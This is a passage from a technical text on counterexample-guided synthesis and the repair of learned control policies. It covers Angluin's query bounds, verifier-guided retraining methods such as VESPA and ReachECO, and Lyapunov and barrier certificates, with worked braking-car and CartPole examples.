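The counterexample at 15 m/s ruled out every value of $b$ from 10 to 22 at once. Solar-Lezama explains in his lecture notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), that a counterexample eliminates the failed candidate and all others that would fail on the same input.

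The number of candidates eliminated depends on which counterexample the verifier returns. If it always returns the worst violation, the first counterexample is 20 m/s and the learner raises $b$ from 0 to 40 metres, so two checks are enough. If it always returns the slowest speed that causes a crash, with speeds measured to a tenth of a metre per second, each counterexample raises $b$ by only one metre. The loop then needs 41 checks, as many as trying 0, 1, 2 and so on with only pass/fail verdicts.

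Bisection does better than that without any counterexamples. If the engineer knows that 100 metres is safe, the learner can test the middle of the remaining range each time and find the answer in at most seven checks. This works only because safety is monotone in $b$, which means if one distance is safe, every longer distance is too.

Suppose the car must also stop within 40 metres of the barrier, and its speed is always between 5 and 20 m/s. Then only 40, 41 and 42 satisfy the specification. The verifier returns "violated" for 50, and a bisection search that treats every violation as a sign of too short a distance would try 75 next. A counterexample at 5 m/s prevents this mistake by showing that the car stops 47.5 metres before the barrier, so 50 is too long. Neural network weights have no comparable order, so bisection can't be used to search them.

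### What a counterexample is worth

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyzes how much counterexamples can reduce the number of proposals a learner needs. The learner tries to identify an unknown set by proposing candidate sets, and a teacher answers "yes" or "no" to each. In the stronger version, each "no" comes with a counterexample, an element that belongs to either the candidate set or the unknown set but not both.

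Suppose a machine has $n$ switches and starts only if certain switches are on and certain others are off. This rule is a conjunction of literals, which are conditions such as "switch 1 is on" ($x_1$) or "switch 3 is off" ($\neg x_3$). Suppose there are three switches and the unknown rule is $x_1 \land \neg x_3$.

The learner starts with a rule that requires all six literals. This rule contradicts itself and allows no setting of the switches, so the counterexample must be a setting that starts the machine, for example on, on, off. The learner deletes the three literals that are false for this setting, which leaves $x_1 \land x_2 \land \neg x_3$. The next counterexample can only be on, off, off. The learner deletes $x_2$, which makes the rule correct.

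Literals that belong to the true rule never disappear, because every counterexample satisfies them. Every counterexample removes at least one wrong literal, so Angluin's bound of $2n+1$ proposals is enough for $n$ switches. For 20 switches that is 41. (The first counterexample always removes half the literals, so in fact there are never more than $n+1$ counterexamples, or 21.)

Without counterexamples, the learner may need $2^n - 1$ proposals, which is 1,048,575 for 20 switches. This is because $2^n$ of the possible rules specify a position for every switch, so each allows exactly one setting, and a "no" eliminates only the rule that the learner proposed. Trying individual settings on the machine doesn't help in the worst case, because each failed attempt also eliminates only one of these rules.

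### When counterexamples don't help

Now suppose the learner has to find a secret string of $n$ bits and may propose only one string at a time. Angluin showed that this can take $2^n - 1$ proposals even with counterexamples, because the teacher can always return the proposed string itself as the counterexample, which only confirms that the guess was wrong.

The switch learner did better because it could start with a rule that allowed nothing. If the string learner could propose the empty set, the only counterexample would be the secret string.

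Majority-vote halving generalises this trick. The learner keeps a list of all candidates that fit the counterexamples so far, and proposes the set of elements that appear in more than half of them. Any counterexample rules out at least half the list, so the learner needs at most about $\log_2 N$ proposals for $N$ candidates, or 20 for a million. For the secret string, each element belongs to only one candidate, so the learner proposes the empty set.

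Halving is rarely practical, because the list is usually far too long to store. The majority vote also may not be a valid candidate. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of learning a ranking, where a majority can put A above B, B above C and C above A. With controllers, the vote of a million candidates might be impossible to verify even if each candidate is simple.

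Solar-Lezama's notes contain a one-line program with the same weakness as the secret string. It asserts that two whole numbers $x$ and $y$ always satisfy $x \ne y + \text{??}$, where $\text{??}$ is a constant the loop must find. No constant works, but each one fails only when $x - y$ equals it, so every counterexample rules out only one constant. With 32-bit numbers, the loop would have to try all 4.3 billion constants before it could report that there is no solution.

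Solar-Lezama concludes that CEGIS works best when wrong candidates fail on many inputs. A counting argument supports this, because if each wrong candidate fails on a fraction $q$ of the inputs, an average input rules out a fraction $q$ of the wrong candidates. This suggests counterexamples become less informative as policies improve and fail on fewer inputs, although a verifier that chooses its counterexamples well can do better than the average.

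The secret-string result also depends on a teacher that always gives the least helpful counterexample. Braverman and colleagues point out that a wrong guess disagrees with the truth on exactly two strings, the guess and the secret. A teacher that picks one of these at random reveals the secret half the time, so the learner needs only a few proposals on average. More generally, they consider teachers whose choice of counterexample would stay the same if the candidate and the target swapped places. They prove that with such a teacher, the expected number of proposals for any finite class is at most proportional to the class's Littlestone dimension, which is 1 for the secret string. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner that predicts one label at a time.

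Real verifiers usually return the first counterexample their search finds rather than a random one. If the counterexamples look alike, restarting the search from random points may help.

### What a learner can ask

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, put CEGIS into a wider framework called oracle-guided inductive synthesis. An oracle is anything that answers the learner's queries, such as a verifier, a simulator or a person. Angluin's theory takes the oracle as given, whereas in synthesis the engineer can choose or build it. Jha and Seshia list the common types of query, shown here for the braking car:

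| Query | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is it acceptable to brake at 20 m when driving at 15 m/s? | No |
| Positive witness | Give an acceptable case | Braking at 12 m when driving at 10 m/s |
| Negative witness | Give an unacceptable case | Braking at 5 m when driving at 10 m/s |
| Counterexample | Is there a known failure for $b = 23$? | 20 m/s, or "none found" |
| Correctness | Is $b = 40$ safe at all speeds? | Yes, or a counterexample |
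| Crafted correctness | Is $b = 23$ safe up to 15 m/s? | Yes |
| Distinguishing input | Does a $b$ other than 23 fit all examples so far? | 24, which differs from 23 at 15.3 m/s |

A falsifier can answer counterexample queries, but correctness queries need a verifier. Crafted correctness queries let the learner change the specification, for example to find out at which speeds a failed candidate is still safe. When the whole specification is too hard to check for every candidate, the learner can use distinguishing inputs to eliminate candidates until only one is left, then run the full check on that one.

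Random tests can also replace the verifier in the loop. Angluin's method tests the $i$-th candidate on

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

random inputs and accepts it if it passes them all. A candidate that fails on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs then gets through with probability at most $\delta/2^i$. Adding this up over all rounds gives at most $\delta$, however long the loop runs. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first candidate needs about 3,700 tests and the tenth about 9,900. The growing number of tests makes up for the extra chances that later candidates have to pass by luck, which was the problem with testing 100 saved versions of a policy and picking a clean one. The result is still only a bound on the failure rate, though, and not a proof.

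### How many counterexamples the loop needs

Jha and Seshia relate the number of examples a loop needs to the teaching dimension of the class of candidates. This is the fewest examples that a teacher who knows the correct candidate needs to rule out all the others, measured for the hardest candidate in the class. Jha and Seshia state that when only one candidate meets the specification, no loop can guarantee success with fewer examples.

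The loop can need many more proposals than the teaching dimension. The secret string has a teaching dimension of 1, because showing the string is enough to identify it, but an unhelpful teacher can force $2^n - 1$ proposals.

The number of counterexamples can also be lower than the teaching dimension, because the proof of the bound does not account for the information in the verifier's "yes". Suppose the set may contain one secret string or nothing at all. Teaching that the set is empty requires showing that all $2^n$ strings are absent, so the teaching dimension is $2^n$. A learner with a verifier can propose the empty set and get either a "yes" or the secret string, so it never needs more than one counterexample. The bound therefore applies when the examples have to identify the answer by themselves.

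Each counterexample rules out some of the wrong candidates, and together the counterexamples have to rule out all of them. Choosing the smallest set that does this is the set cover problem, which Jha and Seshia use to prove that finding the minimum number of queries is NP-hard.

### Smaller counterexamples, limited memory and infinite classes

Verifiers differ in which counterexamples they return, and learners differ in how many they can store. In *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), Jha and Seshia first asked whether these differences matter, and their longer 2015 paper extends the answer. It compares which infinite classes of programs can be learned in each case, but not how long learning takes.

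Whether the verifier returns the smallest counterexample or an arbitrary one doesn't affect what the learner can eventually learn, but it can affect how long learning takes. A learner that receives an arbitrary counterexample can find the smallest by submitting candidates that each contain a single element until the verifier rejects one. In the braking example, returning the lowest failing speed led to 40 counterexamples, while returning the worst failing speed led to a single step.

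Limiting counterexamples to a fixed maximum size makes the loop weaker. For example, a verifier that only searches speeds up to 15 m/s will never reject a braking distance of 23 metres, even if that distance is too short at higher speeds. Similarly, software tools that search for bugs only up to a fixed run length miss bugs that appear only in longer runs.

Another possibility is to allow only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example seen so far. This imitates engineers who simulate a system for about as long as its known good runs. With unlimited memory, this restriction also makes the learner weaker. But if the learner can store only a fixed amount of information, it can learn some classes with this restriction that it couldn't learn without it, while losing others. The reason is that the verifier's replies now depend on past examples, so the learner can use them to reconstruct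 examples it has forgotten. (The braking learner doesn't need this trick, because its current value of $b$ already sums up all the past counterexamples.)

If the class of candidates is infinite, the loop may never end. Suppose $b$ can be any real number, and the verifier always returns a speed halfway between 20 m/s and the fastest speed that the candidate can handle. The counterexamples are then 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 m/s and so on, and the candidates are 10, 22.5, 30.6, 35.2 m and so on. The candidates approach 40 m without reaching it. Rounding each candidate up to a whole metre, or adding a safety margin of one metre to it, makes the loop end.

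Random counterexamples don't always help in an infinite class either. Braverman and colleagues let the secret be any positive whole number and draw the counterexample at random, giving each number half the weight of the one before. If the learner guesses 1 and the secret is 20, the draw has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of revealing the secret. The chance shrinks as the secret grows, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every secret, even though the Littlestone dimension is still 1.

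### What changes with a neural network

Step 2 of the loop requires a candidate that is correct on every past counterexample. A solver can guarantee this, but gradient training can't, because it reduces the average error over the examples and may fix the latest failure by bringing back an earlier one. The verifier can then return that earlier counterexample again, so the argument that the loop must end no longer holds.

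Step 3 fails too. If training doesn't find suitable weights, that doesn't prove that none exist.

The class of candidates is finite, but a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32{,}000}$ possible settings. A limit on the number of rounds based on this figure is too large to be useful in practice.

A counterexample for a policy also contains less information than one in Angluin's theory. In the braking example, a failure at 15 m/s gives the condition $b \ge 22.5$. In CartPole, a counterexample is a start from which the pole falls, and it doesn't include the pushes that would have kept the pole up. Braverman and colleagues study learners that see where they went wrong but not what the correct answer was. With $k$ possible answers, their bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of about $k \log k$. If the answer for one start is a sequence of 200 left or right pushes,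 $k$ can be as large as $2^{200}$, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

If a sound verifier passes the final network, the network still satisfies the specification in the environment model, no matter how the learner found the weights. But the theory doesn't guarantee that training will ever produce such a network. The list of counterexamples also remains useful as a quick test, because a network that fails on an old counterexample can be rejected without running the slower verifier. More of the theory applies when the learner searches for a small program or for a certificate with few coefficients.

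Some evidence suggests that counterexamples help neural learners even without these guarantees. In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) trained a network to write short logical conditions from examples of inputs and outputs, using about 29 million randomly generated programs. They then used the network to find loop invariants, conditions that stay true every time a program repeats a loop. A solver turned each specification into examples, the network proposed conditions, and the solver checked them. When all the proposals failed, the solver used the counterexamples to produce new examples for the network.

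This feedback nearly doubled the number of benchmark problems the network solved. The combined system did about as well as a conventional CEGIS tool but solved a different set of problems. However, Polgreen and colleagues didn't retrain the network on the counterexamples, and the solver only had to check the short conditions the network wrote. Retraining a network and then verifying the network itself is much harder.

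### Finding out why a loop has stalled

A loop can run for a long time without getting closer to a solution. The sequence of counterexamples often shows why:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An old counterexample comes back | The learner didn't fit the whole list, or the learner and verifier use different models | Replay the list on each new candidate before verifying it |
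| Each counterexample changes the candidate only slightly | The verifier returns marginal failures, or each candidate fails on very few inputs | Ask for the worst violation, or for several counterexamples that lie far apart |
| The candidates converge but never pass | The solution lies on the boundary of an infinite class | Add a safety margin or round the parameters |
| Failures alternate between two regions | Fixing one region breaks the other | Train on both together, then try a larger class |
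| No candidate fits the list | The specification is impossible, the class is too small, or a counterexample is false | Replay the counterexamples, then relax one requirement at a time |
| Few rounds, but each takes longer than the last | The search for a candidate or the check is too hard | Time both separately and simplify the slower one |

Simplifying the search for candidates can make the loop much faster. One of the programs in the 2006 experiments counts the 1s in a 16-bit word, using masks and shifts that the computer has to fill in. When all of these were left open, the loop took 31 rounds and 27 minutes, nearly all of it spent searching for candidates. The programmer then specified that the first shift is 1 and that each later shift is a multiple of the one before. The loop still took 29 rounds, but it finished in 22 seconds.

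When failures alternate between two regions, the trainer can look for the cause by training a fresh network on only two counterexamples, one from each region. If it learns both, the original network was probably forgetting old examples. If it can't, the two requirements may conflict, or the network may be too small to satisfy both. If no candidate satisfies both, a solver can prove this for a system as simple as the braking car.

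## Retraining a policy on its counterexamples

A counterexample shows where a policy fails but not which actions would have prevented the failure, so the trainer has to decide how the policy should learn from it.

One option is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever a run violates the specification. The penalty has an effect only if training runs reach a violation, and they almost never will when failures are as rare as those of the depth-10 tree in the CartPole audit.

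The trainer can also add the counterexample and nearby points to the training data. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, list this among the usual ways to repair networks trained on labelled examples. It is harder to apply to a policy, because the starting state from which the policy fails has no label giving the correct action.

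If something can supply better actions, the policy can imitate them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues, 2026) uses a verification tool as the expert whose corrections the network learns to follow. They report up to 70 per cent fewer training episodes in experiments that included Frozen Lake and Sokoban. Both are grid puzzles, where a correct move is much easier to work out than in a continuous system such as CartPole.

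Training can also restart from states shortly before a violation and use reinforcement learning to find better actions. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) records the areas where an agent misbehaves during training, then starts some later episodes in those areas and the rest from the usual distribution of starting states. A verifier can add failures that never occurred during training.

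### Why the violating state comes too late

The action that causes a violation often comes well before it. For example, the car that needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop should start braking 40 metres before the barrier when driving at 20 m/s, but its policy waits until 30 metres. The car then brakes for two seconds and hits the barrier at 10 m/s. With ten decisions per second, the last chance to prevent the crash was 25 steps before it.

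If training restarts ten steps before the crash, the car is 12.5 metres from the barrier and moving at 15 m/s, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Every episode fails whatever the policy does, so the pass/fail reward gives the learner no way to tell better actions from worse ones. At exactly 25 steps before the crash, the car can still stop, but only if it brakes immediately and keeps braking, which an exploring policy will rarely do. Restarting at 35 steps is more useful because the car is 60 metres away and has 20 metres to spare. Restarting much earlier than that mostly adds driving that was never a problem.

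Sometimes an unsafe run contains no single mistake to find. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors add up.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, calculate how far to go back instead of guessing. Their method, ReachECO, begins with a box of states $B_0$ from which the current policy's next action may be unsafe. It then looks for a safe way to continue for $h$ steps:

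$$\exists a_0\ \forall B_1\ \exists a_1\ \forall B_2\ \dots\ \exists a_{h-1}$$

In words, there must be a safe action $a_0$ such that, for every box $B_1$ the system might reach next, there is another safe action, and so on. ReachECO starts the search with $h = 1$. If it finds no safe continuation, it moves back to the box one step earlier and looks for a continuation one step longer. If it reaches the start without finding one, it returns "unknown".

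This exhaustive search can be very slow. Two actions over 25 steps give about 33 million action sequences, before counting the different boxes each action can lead to. Trying only some of the actions is faster but can miss a safe continuation. A faster but rougher test is to run the best available controller from the proposed restart states. If that controller also fails every time, the restart is probably too late.

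### VESPA's loop

*VESPA* uses a fixed number of steps back. Its loop for CartPole works as follows:

1. The verifier moves boxes of states forward from all allowed starts until one of them crosses a safety limit.
2. The program takes the part of that box outside the limit and applies the equations of motion in reverse for ten steps, using the actions it recorded on the way. The result is a counterexample region.
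3. Half of the new training episodes start in these regions, and the other half start from the ordinary starts.
4. The tree trains for another 100,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The first unsafe state in an episode costs 100 points.
5. The verifier checks the new tree. If it proves the tree safe for at least as many steps as the old one, the new tree replaces it. Otherwise the program discards the new tree and trains the old one again with a different random seed.

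The loop ends with a proof, after 11 rounds, or when the verifier runs out of memory at a greater depth than before.

In symbols, with $D_0$ for the ordinary starts, $p$ for the share of episodes that begin in counterexample regions, and $U(b)$ for a uniform draw from region $b$, the starting states come from

$$D = (1-p)\,D_0 + \frac{p}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} U(b_i)$$

where $m$ is the number of regions. Each region gets the same number of episodes on average, however small it is. An episode that starts in a region runs only for the time that remains. If the violation is at step 65, the region is at step 55 and the episode lasts up to 145 steps.

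The experimenters chose to go back ten steps after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 on separate policies set aside for tuning. For MountainCar they went back all 200 steps, to the starting positions, because the first few swings may cause the car to miss its goal. In MountainCar, a new tree replaces the old one if the verifier proves the new tree safe from a larger share of the starting regions.

### What the counterexamples add

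*VESPA* includes a control that uses the same policies, random seeds, penalty, verifier and acceptance rule, but begins every training episode from the ordinary starting states. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the starting states or from chance.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, mean verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
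| CartPole, mean return out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar, starting regions proven safe | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar, runs with a full proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, counterexamples speed up learning. With them, the mean depth reached 85.1 steps after two rounds, while the control needed ten rounds to match that. After three rounds, the run with counterexamples was ahead in 26 of 48 matched pairs and behind in 5, which is hard to explain by chance.

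However, the final gap is only 7.5 steps. The full method gained 28.9 steps and the control gained 21.4, so extra training and the verifier's selection of candidates produced about three-quarters of the improvement. The true gap may be larger, because the table counts only the steps proven before a run ran out of memory, which happened in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the control runs. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps.

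The CartPole policies also lost return, 73 points with the full method and 19 with the control. The paper suggests that this is because training episodes stopped at step 200 while the return counts 500 steps, but the control had the same time limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The median return with counterexamples was still 492, so a minority of the policies must have got much worse while most hardly changed.

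The MountainCar result, 53 proofs against 46, is weaker evidence for counterexamples than it looks. Both methods reached a proof in 42 of the 60 pairs, only the full method did in 11, and only the control did in 4. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 per cent of the time. The 60 runs also aren't independent, because they came from six distinct policies. Where both methods succeeded, counterexamples reduced the average number of rounds from 2.7 to 2.2.

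The experiment supports using counterexamples as starting states, mainly because they save training time. It doesn't measure the benefit of rejecting bad candidates with the verifier, because the control does that too.

### Imitating a corrected policy

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use the failed runs found by their Bayesian search to train a sub-policy, then train the original policy to imitate it. In each failed run, they find the first state at which the policy's action violates the specification, and they train the sub-policy from the states before it. The sub-policy's reward includes a term for how well the run satisfies the specification. They keep only the corrected runs that satisfy it throughout, and train the original policy to make the actions in those runs more likely.

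For this last step they modify PPO. For each corrected action $a$ in state $s$, the update maximises

$$\min\left(r,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_c(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy under repair, $\pi_c$ is the sub-policy, and "clip" keeps $r$ between the two limits. The update raises the probability of the corrected action until it is slightly higher than under the sub-policy, and then the gradient becomes zero.

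In ordinary PPO, the denominator of the probability ratio is the policy before the update, so clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one. Clipping no longer does so when the sub-policy is the denominator. The repair probably stays local because the update uses data from only the failed cases and is short, at 20,000 to 80,000 steps.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared the repaired policy with three policies trained from scratch. The table gives the number of failures that the search found afterwards:

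| Training | CartPole | Two-legged walker | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, with a penalty | 179 | 45 | 42 |
| From scratch, on counterexamples only | 52 | 145 | 18 |
| From scratch, on ordinary runs and counterexamples | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Repair of the original policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a fourth task, swinging up a pendulum, the paper's table lists 89 failures for the repaired policy, but its text reports no failures on any task. The paper also doesn't report the spread of results across repeated runs.

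For CartPole, the repair took 230,000 training steps, while training from scratch on both kinds of run took a million. The 230,000 steps seem to exclude training the original policy, so the saving applies only to someone who already has one. The zeros in the table mean only that a search limited to 200 runs found no failures, and Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that a safety guarantee would require other methods.

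### Repairing the safety critic too

Simulating every failed start after every small change to the weights takes a lot of computation. Differentiating through a long run is also unreliable, because the gradient passes through the policy once per step and can grow enormously. Boetius and Leue propose a safety critic, a second network that predicts the outcome. For a run from state $s_0$, the critic estimates

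$$V(s_0) = \min_{t \le T}\ c(s_t)$$

where $c$ is negative in unsafe states. This is the run's robustness for "always safe".

If the critic wrongly predicts +0.2 for a start whose true value is −0.5, the policy update treats the start as safe and doesn't correct the failure. Boetius and Leue therefore alternate between repairing the critic and repairing the policy. They first train the critic until it gives a negative value to every counterexample on which the current policy fails. Then they train the policy until the critic's value is no longer negative for any of them, while keeping the return as high as possible. They simulate the policy to check whether the failures are gone, and if not, they repeat both repairs.

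Retraining can return the policy to weights already found unsafe. Once the policy has changed, the critic trains only on the new policy's failures, so it may forget the old ones and rate the old weights as safe. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

A starting state that was unsafe under the old policy may be safe under the new one, and a critic whose only input is the state can't distinguish the two cases. The critic would probably also need the policy's action as an input.

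With a verifier in the loop, the final policy is safe in the environment model, but Boetius and Leue don't guarantee that the loop ends. They leave experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well the method performs.

### Smaller boxes and local patches

Trainify, a tool from 2022, changes the policy's inputs rather than its starting states. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the lower and upper limits of the current box, so CartPole's four state variables become eight inputs. The network therefore chooses the same action for every state in a box. Trainify then computes which boxes the system could move to from each box, producing a finite graph. Standard software can check temporal-logic formulas on this graph, including formulas without a time limit.

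If the check fails, Trainify halves the boxes where the violation occurs and continues training. It splits them only along the variables that appear in the specification, which keeps the number of boxes down. The check uses only one action per box from the network, so the network's size hardly affects it.

In experiments on six control tasks, including CartPole and MountainCar, every policy trained this way passed its check. Another verifier could prove only 8 of 16 cases for conventionally trained policies, partly because it didn't support some of the properties. Rewards were about the same for both kinds of training.

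The proof also depends on a general-purpose numerical optimiser to find how far each box can move. If the optimiser misses an extreme value, the graph lacks a possible move and the proof is invalid. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a later framework that also includes verification in training and reports better performance and stronger property guarantees than earlier methods on six benchmarks.

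ReachECO also works with policies that have one action per box, but it changes individual boxes without retraining. Its policies are trained by gradient descent and then converted exactly into circuits of small lookup tables. When the backward search finds a safe continuation, ReachECO writes the new actions into the affected boxes and leaves the others unchanged.

Two repairs can conflict, for example if one requires the cart to go left in a box where another requires it to go right. ReachECO therefore has to find a set of actions that satisfies all repairs. Patching a box also changes which states the system reaches later, so the verifier resumes from the earliest step that the patch affects.

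Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the environment model. If the search tries every action, it also finds a repair whenever the verifier could confirm one. They report successful repairs on cruise control, docking and car-driving tasks. These guarantees are much stronger than those for retraining, but they apply only to policies that divide the state space into finitely many boxes.

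### Forgetting, and violations that move

Retraining changes weights that affect the policy's behavior in many states, so fixing a failure from one starting state can cause a failure from another. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from everywhere except the kitchen. After a repair, it may reach the bed in time from the kitchen but no longer from the living room.

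When a policy forgets, its pass rate on ordinary starts falls or it fails on an old counterexample again. When violations move, each check may find about as many as the last one, but in new places. In Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's walker experiment, training on counterexamples alone left 145 failures, including some that the original policy didn't have.

The mixing ratio controls how much forgetting the training objective allows. With a share $p$ of episodes from counterexamples, the objective is

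$$J = (1-p)\,J_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,J_{\text{counterexamples}}$$

An update that raises the score on counterexamples by 1 point increases $J$ as long as it lowers the score on ordinary starts by less than $p/(1-p)$ points. At $p = 0.5$, the two scores count equally. At $p = 0.9$, $J$ increases even if the learner loses almost nine points on ordinary starts for each point it gains on counterexamples, and at $p = 1$ ordinary starts don't count at all. *VESPA* reports results only for 0.5 and 0, so it's unclear whether another ratio would work better. A sensible approach is to start at 0.5, log the two pass rates separately, and lower $p$ if the ordinary one falls.

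Old counterexamples should also stay in the training set, as they do in CEGIS and in the general repair loop that Boetius and Leue describe.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement* (Baheri, 2023) proves that this kind of loop converges, using Bayesian search and a learner that infers a reward from the failures. However, the proof assumes that each round leaves the policy at least as robust as before, and forgetting violates that assumption. Another of Baheri's theorems gives a lower bound on the final policy's robustness, but that bound gets worse with every round.

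### False alarms as training data

Some of the regions a verifier returns are false alarms. Training on them uses up episodes and may teach the policy to avoid a situation that never occurs. *VESPA*'s mixture gives a false region as many episodes as a real one.

Even if simulated runs from the starts that led to a region all pass, the region may still contain a very rare failure. It therefore makes sense to split the region and verify the pieces, or to give it fewer episodes, rather than delete it.

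False alarms don't seem to have done much harm in the experiments. Most of the first CartPole alarms examined in *VESPA* were false, yet training on the flagged regions still helped. An unreachable state may still need the same action as a reachable one nearby. Trainify splits the boxes without checking whether its counterexamples are real, which adds rounds of training and verification.

### Deciding which candidates to keep

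Retraining can make a policy worse, so each candidate needs to pass a test before it replaces the current policy. *VESPA*'s rule for CartPole depends only on the number of verified steps, so it can accept a candidate that fails from more starts than before, as long as no failure comes earlier. The rule for MountainCar depends on the share of safe starting regions, so it would accept a candidate that fixes 500 regions and breaks 400 others.

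Lu and colleagues use a stricter rule that protects every starting region that has already passed verification. Their method makes small random changes to the network's weights and usually keeps those that improve the worst cases. A barrier in the score stops it from sacrificing a protected region. It repairs the failed regions one at a time, and the verifier checks all regions again at the end.

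The protected regions still passed verification. The method repaired 81.4 per cent of the failed regions for an underwater vehicle, but only 23.5 per cent for MountainCar. *VESPA* did much better on MountainCar with its looser rule, but it used different policies and a different verifier, so the results aren't directly comparable. Strict protection may block some repairs, because a policy sometimes has to get worse in one region before it can improve everywhere. Strict protection is the better choice when a system is already in use and people rely on the behaviour that works.

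None of these rules prevents a policy from getting worse at its task, which is why the CartPole policies could lose return. A simple fix is to also reject any candidate whose average return falls below a chosen level, such as 95 per cent of the original return.

A policy that passes a sound verifier on the eleventh attempt satisfies the specification just as surely as one that passes on the first. Passing every test, by contrast, is weaker evidence that a policy satisfies the specification if the policy was selected from many candidates.

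The time verification takes limits how many candidates the trainer can try. At *VESPA*'s median of three minutes per CartPole check, 11 rounds take about half an hour. If a check takes a day, it is better to verify only candidates that handle the old counterexamples and keep an acceptable return.

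## Learning a safety certificate together with the policy

In the repair loops above, the verifier checks the policy over runs of up to 200 steps, and when a run fails, the trainer still has to work out which action caused the failure. With a certificate, the verifier only has to check single steps. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state, together with an inequality about a single step. If the inequality holds at every state it covers, the specification holds for runs of any length.

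The braking car has a certificate simple enough to write down. The car needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from speed $v$. With $d$ metres left to the barrier, let

$$B(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{10} - d$$

The car can still stop as long as $B$ is zero or less, so the policy is safe if no step takes $B$ from zero or less to above zero.

The policy that waits until 30 metres breaks this rule 25 steps before it crashes. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, $B$ is exactly 0. If the car doesn't brake during the next tenth of a second, it is 38 metres away and $B$ is 2. If the car brakes at $a$ m/s² instead, the next value is

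$$B = 2 - 0.405a + 0.001a^2$$

which falls to 0 at full braking, $a = 5$. So at this one state the learner gets the size of the violation, 2, and a slope, about −0.4 for each extra m/s² of braking. A verdict on the run would have given it a single 0 after the crash.

### A Lyapunov function worked by hand

The barrier $B$ shows that something bad never happens. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target state $x^*$. Write $x'$ for the state that the environment model gives after one step of the policy from $x$. The conditions, as Li and colleagues give them for systems that move in steps, are

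$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{elsewhere}, \qquad V(x') - V(x) \le -\kappa V(x)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. By the last condition, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value after $t$ steps, so it shrinks to zero, and the only state with value zero is the target.

Take a system with one state variable, $x' = 1.2x + u$. Without control, $x$ grows by 20 per cent at every step. The policy is $u = -kx$, with a single weight $k$, and the candidate is $V = x^2$. Then

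$$V(x') - V(x) = \left((1.2-k)^2 - 1\right)x^2$$

so $V$ decreases when $(1.2-k)^2$ is below 1, which means $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2. The table compares this with a bare verdict on the specification "starting from $x = 1$, stay between −10 and 10 for 200 steps".

| $k$ | Verdict on the run | Change in $V$ at $x = 1$ | Slope of that change in $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | violated | +0.21 | −2.2 |
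| 0.19 | satisfied | +0.02 | −2.02 |
| 0.5 | satisfied | −0.51 | −1.4 |
| 2.5 | violated | +0.69 | +2.6 |

At $k = 0.1$ the violation is 0.21 and its slope is −2.2, so raising $k$ reduces it. A gradient step of size 0.05 raises $k$ from 0.1 to 0.21, and $V$ now decreases. At $k = 2.5$ the slope has the opposite sign, so lowering $k$ reduces the violation. The verdict is "violated" in both cases, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower $k$.

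The policy with $k = 0.19$ passes the 200-step check but fails the certificate. Under it, $x$ grows by 1 per cent per step and first exceeds 10 at step 232. The certificate covers unlimited time, so it is a stricter test than the time-limited specification. Failing it doesn't prove that the policy violates that specification.

In this example the inequality holds at every $x$ other than zero or at none of them. With a neural network it usually holds only in some region around the target, and runs must not leave that region. Li and colleagues therefore pick a box and a level $\rho$, and have the verifier prove that every state in the box either has $V \ge \rho$ or satisfies the decrease condition with $x'$ still in the box. No run can then leave the set of states in the box where $V < \rho$. Requiring the decrease in the whole box would often fail even for a valid certificate, because the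 policy may be unable to bring back states in the corners.

A smaller problem arises near the target, where $V$ and its decrease both shrink to zero and a solver with a numerical tolerance can't distinguish a tiny decrease from none. The usual fix is to exclude a small ball around the target from the check, so the proof shows only that runs reach the ball.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

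Many specifications combine "never" with "eventually". Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use one function for both. For two levels $\alpha > \beta$ and a small $\epsilon > 0$, they require:

- $V(x) \le \beta$ at every allowed start
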